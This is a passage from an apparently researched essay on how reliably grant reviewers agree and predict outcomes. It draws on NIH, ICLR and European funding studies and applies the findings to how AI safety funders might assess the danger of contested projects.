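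The 59 percent counts a grant that lost in a few draws the same as one that lost in half of them. It means that most of the funded grants depended to some extent on who reviewed them, not that a typical winner had a 59 percent chance of losing. Wang also cites an earlier study in which even the top proposal in a competition would have missed the funding line between 9 and 35 percent of the time, depending on which pair of reviewers assessed it.

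### Why strong proposals are harder to tell apart

The least agreement appeared in mock reviews of applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and her colleagues reported on 43 experienced reviewers who had scored 25 real applications, following NIH's procedure as closely as they could. The researchers found no agreement among the reviewers on which applications were better. According to UW–Madison, where most of the researchers worked, the reviewers' scores could not distinguish between the proposals that remained after the weaker ones were eliminated.

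A larger experiment produced a similar result. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, used scores that 412 scientists gave to 48 applications, with about 26 reviewers for each. With three reviewers, reliability was only 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for a single reviewer. Reaching 0.5 would take twelve reviewers. Reviewers agreed least about an application's significance, for which reaching 0.5 would take 17 to 21 reviewers.

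Reviewers agreed most about the applicant, and Forscher and colleagues suspect this is because reviewers could count publications and past grants. Relying on these counts makes reviewers agree whether or not the counts are evidence about the project. People judging the danger of an AI project could likewise agree because they all rely on the founders' reputations.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, disputed the conclusion many people drew from the 2018 result, that peer review is arbitrary. NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, some after revision, so the reviewers were comparing strong proposals with each other. This lowers reliability even if reviewers judge as well as ever.

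Single-rater reliability falls when proposals are more alike, even if reviewers disagree no more than before, because it is the variance between proposals divided by the sum of that variance and the variance between reviewers of the same proposal. Suppose that in a full competition the variance between proposals is 1 and the variance between reviewers is 2. Reliability is then 1/3. If only the best proposals are kept and the variance between them is 0.2, reliability falls to 0.2/2.2, or 0.09, with the same variance between reviewers.

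Erosheva and colleagues measured reviewer agreement using scores from 2,076 NIH applications and 72 applications reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. The reliability of a single reviewer's score was 0.34 and 0.37, respectively, across all applications. In both sets, the estimate fell to zero when they kept only about the top 70 percent of applications or fewer. They also showed that with two or three reviewers per proposal, the usual statistical method can give an estimate of zero even when the true reliability is higher. For the 2018 study, the plausible range for single-reviewer reliability was 0 to 0.14. At 0.14, the average score from three reviewers would have a reliability of 0.33.

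| Reviews | Proposals compared | One reviewer | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Institute of Biological Sciences (Erosheva and colleagues) | all applications | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| NIH, actual reviews (Erosheva and colleagues) | all applications | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Four Norwegian funders (Hesselberg and colleagues) | nearly all applications | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.55 |
| Australian Research Council (Jayasinghe and colleagues) | about the top 78 percent | 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.41 to 0.44 |
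| NIH, mock reviews (Forscher and colleagues) | only applications that NIH eventually funded | about 0.08 | 0.2 |

The table mostly supports the objection, since the lowest figure comes from the most selected group. But the Norwegian reviewers scored nearly the whole range of proposals and still agreed little more than the Australian ones, so selection can't fully explain the low agreement.

Reviewers are fairly good at recognising weak proposals. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson found in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund in 81 to 82 percent of the poorer cases but only 33 to 35 percent of the best ones. A funder that wants to discard the bottom half of its applications can therefore rely on a few reviewers. But a funder with 100 very promising applications and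 money for 60, roughly the position of the UK's Alignment Project, needs reviewers to tell strong proposals apart. Erosheva and colleagues think reviewers might do that better if funders made it a separate task, for example by having them compare good proposals directly, but they did not test this.

### What discussion does

Many funders hold a meeting so that reviewers can correct one another. Pier's group studied such meetings in *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017). They recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers for four mock panels, gave the panels overlapping sets of applications from a pool of 25, and filmed the meetings. The study probably used the same mock reviews as the 2018 one, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

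In each panel, three reviewers first scored an application on NIH's scale, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel then discussed the half of its applications with the best early scores, and everyone gave a final score. Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none. Agreement within a panel rose from 0.090 before discussion to 0.665 after it, but agreement between panels fell from 0.231 to −0.052 as each panel converged on a different view.

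The panels could end up far apart on the same application, as they did on one the researchers called Abel. Its assigned reviewers' early scores averaged 2.0, 2.7, 3.3 and 3.7 in the four panels. After discussion, the first two panels still gave it about 2 and 3, while the third moved to 5. The fourth panel didn't discuss it because its early scores there were in the bottom half.

The films suggest how this happens. Another application, Molloy, started with an average score of 3.0 in two panels. In one panel, all three reviewers announced a final score of 4. The chair then said that the concerns were serious and that 4 was a very good score, and within moments all three changed their scores to 5. They had learned something about how their colleagues interpreted a 4, but nothing new about Molloy. The other panel stayed at 3.

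Only twelve applications reached discussion in two or more panels, so chance could account for some of the divergence. A Finnish study with more applications had a similar result. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which both assessed the same 65 health research applications. According to Wang, the panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the simple averages of their members' earlier scores.

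Discussion may change fewer decisions than these examples suggest. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites studies estimating that it moves only 10 to 13 percent of proposals across the funding line. Discussion can also bring out a fact that only one reviewer knew, which is useful to a funder assessing danger. But it makes the final scores useless as a measure of agreement. A funder learns less from five people who conclude that an AI project is safe after discussing it together than from five who write down that conclusion separately.

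The general picture has one apparent exception. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* (2015), Pina, Hren and Marušić reported very high agreement among reviewers of European research fellowships and training grants, even before the reviewers met. They suggest that the high quality of the applications may be part of the reason. If most proposals deserve a high score, reviewers who score everything highly will give similar scores without distinguishing one proposal from another. Hesselberg and colleagues found a similar pattern at one Norwegian funder, which had the closest reviewer scores of the four funders they studied but the lowest single-rater reliability, at 0.18.

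### AI researchers judging AI papers

Medical reviewers might disagree unusually often, or proposals might be unusually hard to judge. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest AI research conferences, publishes its reviewers' ratings, which help check both explanations. ICLR reviewers are the sort of people a funder would often ask to assess a technical AI proposal, and they judge finished papers, which should be easier than judging plans.

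Reviewers at ICLR, a machine learning conference, agree only weakly about the same paper. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, fitted a statistical model to five years of ratings that reviewers gave before any discussion. The model's estimate of the correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same paper fell from 0.27 at the 2023 conference to 0.19 at the 2027 conference, whose reviews appeared in autumn 2026. Over those years the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 to 40,458.

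Arbuzov and colleagues then simulated the 2027 conference, accepting the 32 percent of papers with the best average ratings. When they repeated the simulation with new reviewers, 47 percent of the accepted papers were accepted again, compared with the 32 percent expected from random selection. Using the 2023 figures, 56 percent were accepted again. The simulations also turned away some of the strongest papers, meaning those that would place in the best 10 percent if a large number of reviewers rated them separately. With the 2023 figures the conference rejected an eighth of these papers, and with the 2027 figures it rejected a quarter.

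These results come from a model, since nobody held the conference twice. The model also defines a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers have in common, so a mistake they all make would count as quality. The ratings for 2026 and 2027 come from incomplete snapshots. Still, the 0.19 figure is close to what the Australian and Norwegian funders recorded.

Careless reviewing does not seem to explain the decline. Between 2023 and 2025, the ratings of a single paper varied slightly less than before, but the estimated variance between papers fell by a third because fewer papers stood out as clearly good. Erosheva and colleagues described the same effect for grants. In 2027, the average paper had about three reviews, down from nearly four in 2026, and reviewers had four rating levels instead of six. In the model, these two changes caused most of the accepted list's decline that year.

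Discussion with authors and other reviewers made ICLR's ratings agree more, as it did in the NIH panels. In 2025 the correlation between two ratings of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33, as reviewers raised 30 percent of ratings and lowered 1.5 percent. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated such changes without adding new information about the papers. In the simulation, reviewers agreed more but the accepted list got slightly worse. Real discussions may add information, but the scores alone don't show how often they do. At NeurIPS, another large AI conference, two separate committees assessed 882 papers in 2021, and the correlation between their average scores rose only from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it.

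About three in ten of the ICLR papers that authors did not withdraw had one review with a rating at least two points below all the others. Reviewers later raised half of those low ratings. This does little harm if the reviewer had misread the paper. But a lone reviewer who thinks an AI project is dangerous will give the same kind of outlying score, and may feel the same pressure to move towards the majority.

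### Agreement about danger

None of these studies measured whether reviewers agree on how likely a project is to harm outsiders, and it is unclear whether anyone has. The nearest evidence is about the risk that a project fails. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, had 605 experienced reviewers score two short summaries of imaginary medical proposals. One described a proposal with no weaknesses, and the other added a problem with the research plan, the lead researcher or both. In the version with a weak plan, for instance, bad first-stage results could have made the later stages impossible.

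Between 65 and 88 percent of reviewers gave the riskier proposal the worse score, with the highest figure when both problems were present. But they disagreed about how much worse the score should be, and the scores spread out more as the risk increased. Reliability across the groups was only 0.15. A questionnaire meant to measure each reviewer's appetite for risk did not predict the overall scores they gave.

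If judgements about harm follow the same pattern, reviewers of an AI project might mostly agree that it carries some danger but disagree widely about whether the danger is large enough to refuse the grant. This is only a guess. Reviewers often see research plans fail, but none of them has seen a safety project cause a catastrophe, so they have had much less chance to learn the warning signs.

Reviewers' reliability would also depend on which projects they compared. Experts would probably agree that a small grant for pure mathematics is harmless and that a plan to release software for hacking power stations is dangerous, so they would look very reliable if the set of proposals included both. A funder that considers only contested projects has already selected the cases where agreement is poor. Even if reviewers agreed well on average about danger across all its applications, the funder would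 learn little about how far they would agree on another project like Resolution.

A funder could cheaply measure how far its own assessors agree. It would need to ask several of them to estimate the chance of serious harm from the same set of proposals, both ordinary and contested, and to write down their answers before discussing them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons already collect separate opinions from several people on the same project, so they would mainly have to add a question about harm.

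## Do reviewers' judgements predict how projects turn out?

Validity is how closely reviewers' judgements match what later happens. Reviewers who agree because they all rely on the applicant's reputation will predict results only as well as reputation does.

Low reliability also limits how well scores can predict results, because the part of a score that depends on who reviewed the proposal is unrelated to how the project goes. The correlation between a panel's average score and any later result can't exceed the square root of the average's reliability. If the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.43, as in the earlier example, the maximum correlation is about 0.66. Actual correlations are well below that, though researchers disagree about how far.

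### What grant scores predict

Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reprints a 2015 paper in which Li and Agha followed 137,215 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008. NIH gives each application a percentile score that ranks it against others the same committee reviewed, and a lower score is better. Li and Agha counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, and the citations those papers had received by 2013.

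A score one standard deviation worse, or about 10 percentile points, was associated with 18.6 percent fewer citations. Some of that gap could come from the applicant's reputation or the field's citation habits, so the researchers compared grants from the same committee in the same year and adjusted for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, degrees and institution. The gap was still 14.8 percent, which suggests that reviewers noticed something in the proposals that a CV would not have shown.

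This is an average over many grants, and individual grants vary widely. Grants received 291 citations on average, with a standard deviation of 574. A drop of 14.8 percent from the mean is about 43 citations, less than a tenth of the standard deviation, so a ten-point gap between two proposals is only weak evidence of which will do better.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants in the same data that had scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the score accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in citations. If one grant were picked at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score 54 percent of the time, counting ties as half (an area under the curve of 0.54). A coin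 toss would give 50 percent and a perfect score 100 percent. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17 percent produced no citations.

Review scores at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH, had a similar record. In *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, Lauer and colleagues (2015) studied 6,873 of the institute's grants and tested whether the scores predicted which ones would produce papers among the most cited tenth on their topic. The area under the curve was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Grants with better scores produced somewhat more of these papers, but they also received more money, and the number of top papers per million dollars was not linked to the score.

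Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, suspects that Fang and colleagues got a weaker result than Li and Agha by modelling raw citation counts, which a few very highly cited grants can dominate. Clancy prefers Li and Agha's proportional model. The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, since the 0.54 depends only on whether a grant was above or below the median. But the two results are compatible, because a small real effect can be easy to detect in 137,000 grants and still be almost useless for choosing between two of them.

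Wider reviews of the literature mostly agree. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2018) summarised 105 papers and concluded that peer review is at best a weak predictor of research performance, although it can weed out bad proposals. *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures* (Gallo and Glisson, 2018) was a little more positive. It reviewed 48 studies that tested review decisions against some measure of quality or results. Of the studies that included unfunded applicants, 91 percent found that the decisions had at least some validity, compared with 71 percent of the rest. Many of the effects were small, and several studies suggested that reviewers can tell poor proposals from better ones but can't rank the best.

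### The projects nobody funded

Most of these tests underestimate reviewers because every application has a score, but usually only the funded ones have results. A funder can't see whether the proposals it rejected would have failed, so the tests miss how well reviewers identify weak proposals, which they seem to do best.

Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, use a test for trainee pilots to illustrate the problem. Test scores had a correlation of 0.64 with completing pilot school, but only 0.18 among the 13 percent of applicants with the best scores. The correlation was lower because nearly everyone left in the sample had done well on the test, not because the test was any worse.

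A standard formula shows the size of the effect. Let r be the correlation across all applications, and u the standard deviation of scores among the funded ones divided by the standard deviation among all of them. If the relationship is the same at every score, the correlation among funded applications will be

ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If scores follow a bell curve and a funder pays for the top fifth, the standard deviation of scores among funded projects is about 0.47 times that among all applications. A true correlation of 0.3 between scores and outcomes then shrinks to about 0.15, and the share of variation that scores explain falls from 9 percent to about 2 percent. The 1 percent that Fang and colleagues found therefore shows that reviewers give little help in choosing among strong applications, but not that they would do equally badly across the full range.

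Lindner and Nakamura worked at the NIH centre that manages most of these reviews, so they had a reason to defend them, but their other objections are also sound. About 15 percent of the awards they examined went to applications that would not have been funded on scores alone. NIH staff chose these individually, and Li and Agha found that the few funded grants with very bad scores did better than expected. NIH also negotiates changes after review, so the project that produces the results may differ from the one reviewers scored. Citations are a poor measure of good science, because researchers often cite whatever supports their argument, and even highly cited findings can turn out to be wrong.

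Researchers have tried several ways to get around the missing results. In 2009 a US stimulus law gave NIH money for projects it would normally have rejected. *Project selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2015) compared these projects with regular grants. According to Clancy, the regular grants produced 13 percent more publications, and 7 percent of the regular grants led to a paper in the most cited 5 percent, compared with 4 percent of the stimulus grants. Wang describes a comparison at the heart institute that found no clear difference in citation impact per dollar.

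AI conference papers offer another way to test reviewers' judgements, because rejected papers often appear elsewhere. Wang took 10,625 papers that ICLR had rejected and ranked them by average review score. He selected the highest-ranked papers, up to a tenth of the number ICLR had accepted, and their later citations put them 6.6 percentile points above a random selection. He could find citation records for only about 70 percent of the rejected papers.

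In *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) studied 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder. They estimated each proposal's chance of funding and used it to correct for the missing results of unfunded proposals. The correction assumes that a reviewer's workload affected which proposals won but not how the research went. Scores predicted results weakly or not at all, except when the reviewer's own publications closely matched the proposal. When one of these specialists gave a score one step worse on a five-step scale, the project received 63 percent fewer citations. Specialists were usually right when they disliked a proposal, but they made large errors about the ones they liked best.

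If that pattern holds for AI, a funder should give more weight to an alignment specialist who doubts that a project will work than to one who praises it. None of these studies measured harm, so they don't show that specialists are good at predicting it.

### What would count as a result for a safety claim?

Citations are a flawed measure, but a funder can count them for thousands of grants within a few years. Funders have no comparable measure for checking a claim that an AI project will raise or lower the chance of catastrophe.

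One reason is that both sides expect the usual outcome, which is no catastrophe. Suppose one reviewer puts the chance that a certain kind of project causes a catastrophe at 10 percent, and another puts it at 1 percent. If a project ends harmlessly, someone who began by trusting them equally should now favour the optimist by only 52 to 48, because the worried reviewer had given that outcome a 90 percent chance and the optimist 99 percent. It would take 25 such projects in a row, all independent and all harmless, to make the odds ten to one. If the two estimates were 1 percent and 0.1 percent, it would take about 255. A catastrophe would shift the odds much faster, but only after the money had been spent and the damage done.

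The claim that leaving work undone would lead to harm is even harder to check. If a funder pays for Resolution and no disaster follows, Resolution's methods may have prevented one, or there may never have been much danger.

A grant can also contribute to harm indirectly. A safety group might use it to publish a method for checking the work of AI agents. A company could adapt the method to train a stronger model, another company could copy the model, and a criminal could use the copy to attack a hospital. The grant would have contributed to the attack, but so would everyone else in the chain, and the first company might have invented the method itself a few months later. There is no agreed way to divide the blame in such cases.

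Large contested projects are also rare, so a funder can't average over many of them as Li and Agha did with grants. Most of Coefficient Giving's largest grants are also too recent to judge.

Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that some of the harms these funders worry about may appear only in the future, which limits what they can learn about their strategies now. Green-Lowe, the critic of informal grantmaking, contrasted AI governance with malaria, where a funder can see whether cases fall where it spent money and gradually learn which grants work. Grantmakers in AI governance get little feedback of this kind, so years of experience may not make them better judges.

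### Two bets on AI companies

Philanthropists have already made large bets on AI developers for reasons of safety, and enough time has passed to ask whether they were right.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), now Coefficient Giving, explained why it had recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. It mainly wanted influence, so its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other board member. OpenAI's staff reviewed the explanation before it was published, and Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky had close personal ties to some of them.

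The main criticism came within weeks, when Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if the money did not matter much to OpenAI, the company must instead be gaining Open Philanthropy's approval of it as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined.

OpenAI went on to become one of the leading AI developers. Critics say it sped up AI progress and added to the hype, which left less time to prepare. Karnofsky has agreed that faster progress is bad for that reason, all else being equal.

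In the forum discussion *what happened to the openphil openai board seat*, a defender of the grant replied that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to establish what difference any board member makes. The defender also rejected the idea that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant, saying that OpenAI's Sam Altman had been happy for Open Philanthropy to join but did not need it to.

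That is a good answer to the charge that the $30 million created a dangerous company, but a weaker one to Hoffman, who had also assumed that OpenAI did not need the money and was worried about the endorsement. It also makes the case for the grant depend almost entirely on influence that the defender says is hard to demonstrate.

Anthropic raises the same problem in a different form. Former OpenAI staff founded it, and its first investors in 2021 included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money also supports much of the AI safety field. Tallinn has since described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He says prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so without him Anthropic would probably have taken it from ordinary venture capitalists. He also argues that his philanthropy matters most if AI advances quickly, which is when his investments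 would be worth most. He concedes that he can't easily sell shares in private companies, so the policy works less well if dangerous AI arrives soon.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, turned down a chance to invest mainly because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something he thought increased the danger. Tallinn says the worry about signalling made him hesitate at the time too. Another critic told Tallinn that Anthropic would have struggled more at the start without the two investors, and might have lost much of its support if people worried about AI had refused to back it. Tallinn replied that it would have raised as much anyway, perhaps on better terms. He said having investors who cared about safety may have helped it recruit, but thought this unclear. He doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined, though he accepts that the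 difference may not have shown yet.

The two sides mostly agree about what happened. Both companies became leading developers, and neither has caused a global catastrophe. They disagree about whether OpenAI would have been less careful without Karnofsky on its board, whether Anthropic would have grown as fast with different investors, and whether Anthropic's rivals would have moved more slowly without it. Even a catastrophe might not settle these disagreements, because it could come from a company that neither funder had backed.

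Some smaller questions did have answers. In 2017 Open Philanthropy could have written down the chance that OpenAI would change a specific safety policy within three years at Karnofsky's urging. Hoffman could have estimated how many new employees would mention the grant as a reason for joining. Each answer would have tested part of the argument, though neither would have shown whether the grant was good for the world.

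### Nearer outcomes that a funder could score

A funder can do the same for new grants by turning each kind of safety claim into a prediction with a deadline.

| Safety claim | Prediction to score | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The work itself is dangerous | An AI agent or an intruder gets past the project's security controls within a year | Whether a breach could have become a disaster |
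| The project will cause capability spillover | An AI developer uses the project's methods to train a more capable system within two years | Whether the developer would soon have found the methods anyway |
| The project will speed up competition or give false reassurance | A developer cites the project's results when it drops a precaution | Whether it would have dropped the precaution regardless |
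| Leaving the work undone would lead to harm | A leading developer adopts one of the project's safety methods within three years | Whether the method prevented any harm |

Each assessor would write down a probability before the funder decides. Suppose one gives capability spillover a 40 percent chance and another gives it 5 percent. A common scoring method squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the spillover appears, the first assessor's penalty is 0.36 and the second's is 0.90. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.0025. One project proves very little, but an assessor who makes several predictions about every AI grant would build a record within a few years.

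Researchers are starting to test ordinary grant reviewers in this way. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* registers an experiment, scheduled for December 2025 to January 2026, that assigns proposals to reviewers at random and measures the errors in their predictions. Random assignment matters because specialists might otherwise get the proposals whose results are easiest to predict.

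Capability spillover would be harder to score than a publication count. AI companies often keep their training methods secret, so a funder would miss some cases of spillover and could wrongly conclude that the worried assessors had exaggerated the risk. The funder would also need to define "more capable" in advance, for example as a specific gain on a named test, and ask someone with no stake in the grant to judge the result.

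The funder should also score reviewers' predictions about rejected projects that went ahead with other funding. Otherwise it would rarely find out when it had been too cautious.

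## Do funders avoid risky research, and is that caution useful when the risk is harm to others?

Scientists have long complained that grant committees prefer projects that are likely to succeed. If they are right, a funder that copies ordinary peer review may reject ambitious AI safety work just because it might fail. The evidence mostly supports the complaint, but nearly all of it concerns the risk of failure. The usual remedy, tolerating more risk, would be a bad rule for projects that could harm other people.

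### Riskier grants win renewal less often

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 grant cycles that NIH funded between 1980 and 2015. The grants were R01s, NIH's standard award for scientists who run their own laboratories, or close equivalents. When a cycle ends, the scientist can compete for a renewal, and 45.2 percent of the cycles in the study led to one. Azoulay and Greenblatt used the papers from each cycle to measure in four ways how much risk the scientist had taken, then compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth.

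| Measure of risk-taking | How the researchers calculated it | Fall in renewal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | gap in citations between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 points (20.5 percent) |
| Disruption | how far later papers cite the grant's work without citing what it built on | 11.1 points (24.4 percent) |
| Pivoting | share of topic combinations that were new to the scientist | 6.9 points (15.2 percent) |
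| Standing out | share of topic combinations that no comparable NIH grantee was proposing | 4.0 points (9.5 percent) |

These comparisons adjust for the scientist's age, citations and earlier funding, and for the institution, the committee and the year. Azoulay and Greenblatt acknowledge that they still show only correlations. The measures use results the committee could already see, so a grant that produced one famous paper and one that nobody cited might lose its renewal because of the uncited one, even if the reviewers had nothing against risk. When the researchers also adjusted for the number of papers and the standing of the journals, the penalty shrank in some cases but did not disappear.

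The data also leave out every application that NIH rejected the first time. If committees had already removed the riskiest proposals, the full penalty would be larger than the table shows.

Some penalty may be reasonable. Scientists can be overconfident about their own ideas, and a scientist who moves to a new subject may do worse work. In the NIH data, those who pivoted and won renewal published fewer papers in the next cycle. Azoulay and Greenblatt therefore looked for signs that the penalty was too large. They reasoned that caution makes least sense when little is known about a project's likely value, because such projects have the best chance of exceeding expectations. On most measures, the penalty was larger for newer research areas and for new investigators.

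They also tested whether the risky grants that won renewal turned out better than the safe ones, as they should if committees hold risky work to a higher standard. Patents cited papers from the riskier renewed grants more often, although for extreme outcomes the result reversed after they adjusted for earlier productivity. This is moderate evidence that NIH is too cautious, but patent citations capture only one kind of value, the use of research in inventions.

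### Novel research and risky research

Azoulay and Greenblatt also measured novelty, as the share of topic combinations that had first appeared in the medical literature within the previous three years. Novel grants were renewed more often, by about the same margin as risky grants were renewed less often. A project can be new without being likely to fail. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's proposal that bacteria cause stomach ulcers contradicted decades of medical opinion but was fairly easy to test. Marshall tested it by swallowing the bacteria, and he developed an inflamed stomach.

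Other researchers have found that evaluators penalize novelty itself. The best test is an experiment that Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran as part of an internal Harvard Medical School grant competition for research on an endocrine-related disease. They described it in *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012) and later published it as *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). The researchers tried to attract many proposals of varying novelty, and recruited 142 faculty members to evaluate the 150 they received. They assigned the proposals at random, an average of 15 to each evaluator. Evaluators and applicants did not know each other's identities.

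Boudreau and colleagues counted a proposal as novel if it combined medical keywords that had never appeared together in published literature. A proposal one standard deviation more novel than another ranked 4.5 percentile points lower, or about seven places out of 150. Doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of the gap. The researchers found little sign that evaluators were protecting their own work, and thought it more likely that experts have trouble judging ideas far from what they know.

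The European Research Council began in 2007 with the explicit aim of funding "high-risk/high-gain" research. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan tested whether it did so in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (2022). The published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), reports that applicants with a history of highly novel work were less likely to win. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (2021) reports a similar pattern in a Swiss programme for breakthrough research. Scientists who did novel work were more likely to apply, but evaluators rated them lower and they won less often.

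These results can fit with the NIH ones. An NIH committee considering a renewal can see that a new idea has already produced papers, while applicants in the Harvard-style experiment and the two European programmes were asking for money to start. Novelty may count against an idea until it has produced some results. That would matter for AI safety, where funders often have to decide before there are any.

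### Where the caution comes from

Reviewers may not dislike novel proposals when they score them alone. Feliciani and colleagues (2026) studied ten years of applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, where reviewers score proposals separately before a panel meets. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) summarises the study, and Franzoni is an author of both. Before the panel met, reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores on average. After the panel meetings, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win than conventional ones with the same score and budget in the same call. The average success rate was 21.4 percent, so this was a relative reduction of 7 to 9 percent.

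A panel that has to agree may settle on proposals nobody objects to, and unusual proposals give people more to object to. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite an experiment in which evaluators lowered their scores after seeing colleagues' criticism more than they raised them after seeing praise. ICLR's reviewers, however, raised far more ratings than they lowered, so discussion does not always pull scores down. Some funders now avoid the need for agreement by letting a single panel member promote a proposal, or by choosing among good proposals by lottery.

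AI safety funders rarely use panels of this kind, but individual officials can be cautious too. From 1990 to 2006, the US National Science Foundation let its programme directors make small exploratory grants without outside review. The grants produced important science, according to an evaluation that Franzoni and Veugelers cite, but the directors spent only a small part of the money available.

Scoring forms can also make it hard for funders to identify the risky projects they say they want. Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan pointed out in 2023 that many funders collect one score for a project's impact, which combines how valuable a result would be with how likely it is. Suppose one project has a 2 percent chance of a benefit worth $500 million, and another has an 80 percent chance of a benefit worth $12.5 million. Both have an expected benefit of $10 million, so a careful reviewer would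 give them the same score and have no way to record that the first could be a breakthrough. If reviewers rated chance and value separately, the funder could decide how many long shots to support.

### Grants that tolerate failure

Some funders have tried to encourage risky research by changing the terms of their grants. In 2011 Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with those funded by NIH. The institute gives longer grants and doesn't require preliminary results or expect early success. According to Franzoni and Veugelers's summary of the findings, its scientists worked on newer topics, broadened their research more after being funded, and produced more hits and more flops. The institute also chooses its scientists differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the grant terms.

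Programmes for risky research remain small. In 2021, NIH made 106 awards under its high-risk schemes, worth $329 million over five years. Azoulay and Greenblatt put that at 1.8 percent of the money for its standard grants that year. Austria's national science fund runs a programme called 1000 Ideas. Its board first checks whether anonymous applications are scientifically plausible and risky enough to qualify, as Vingre explains in *Funding high-risk research*.

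### Do AI safety funders discourage ambition?

In 2026 Dan Braun, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that he wished the typical AI safety researcher were much more ambitious. He thought jobs and funding both discouraged ambition. He also thanked people whose ambitious projects had not worked out, unless the projects were "likely to be actively harmful".

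Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research agreed about jobs but not about funding. He was glad that some ambitious theoretical work had happened, but could not think of an ambitious direction that he wanted the field to encourage more. His main example of misplaced ambition was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its answers. He thought it had probably been bad for the field, because talented people could have done something more useful and because its ambitious aims had made the research worse. Redwood has received large grants from Coefficient Giving, so he was judging a funding system that had benefited his own organisation.

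Braun replied that he expected more from ambitious work than Shlegeris did, and listed some interpretability research among his examples. He accepted that such work gets funded, but still worried that ambitious proposals are very hard to evaluate because they seldom have good short-term milestones. Another commenter thought that only a few dozen people could seriously assess the most ambitious proposals, and that those people tend to prefer their own research directions.

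A Coefficient Giving grantmaker said the funder had granted about $40 million over the previous year to people using mathematical methods to seek stronger assurance of safety. The grantmaker said this didn't settle how strongly funders discourage ambition, but it does rule out the idea that they refuse to pay for it. The figure can't include the Resolution grant, which alone is four times as large. It also doesn't show how many ambitious proposals the funder turned down, which a test like Azoulay and Greenblatt's would need.

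Shlegeris and Braun were mostly arguing about the risk of failure. If Shlegeris is right about interpretability, the field lost money and years of skilled work. *Some thoughts on mech interp* objects to the same research for a different reason, that a mature science of how networks work would help people design better algorithms and so speed up AI. Someone making either criticism might give an interpretability proposal a low score. But a funder persuaded by Shlegeris should look for a better use of the money, while one persuaded by the second criticism should worry more the better the project goes. Braun's exception for harmful work doesn't settle this dispute, because people disagree about which projects it covers.

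### Why tolerance for failure does not extend to harm

A funder can tolerate a failure rate that would end a scientist's career, because it can lose no more than the grant and it makes many grants whose results are largely independent. Suppose it makes 100 grants of $1 million, each with a 5 percent chance of producing $50 million in benefits and otherwise producing nothing. The funder can expect about five successes, and has a 96 percent chance of at least two, which is enough to cover the cost of all 100 grants.

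Now suppose that each of the 100 projects has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent. In the first case, making more grants brought the funder closer to a good average result, but here it makes catastrophe more likely. If the projects shared a weakness, their catastrophes would tend to happen together, so the chance of at least one would be lower. The funder still couldn't count on the other grants to make up for a catastrophe.

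The limit on losses also protects only the funder, which may record the same $1 million loss whether a project fails without harming anyone or does $1 billion of damage to strangers.

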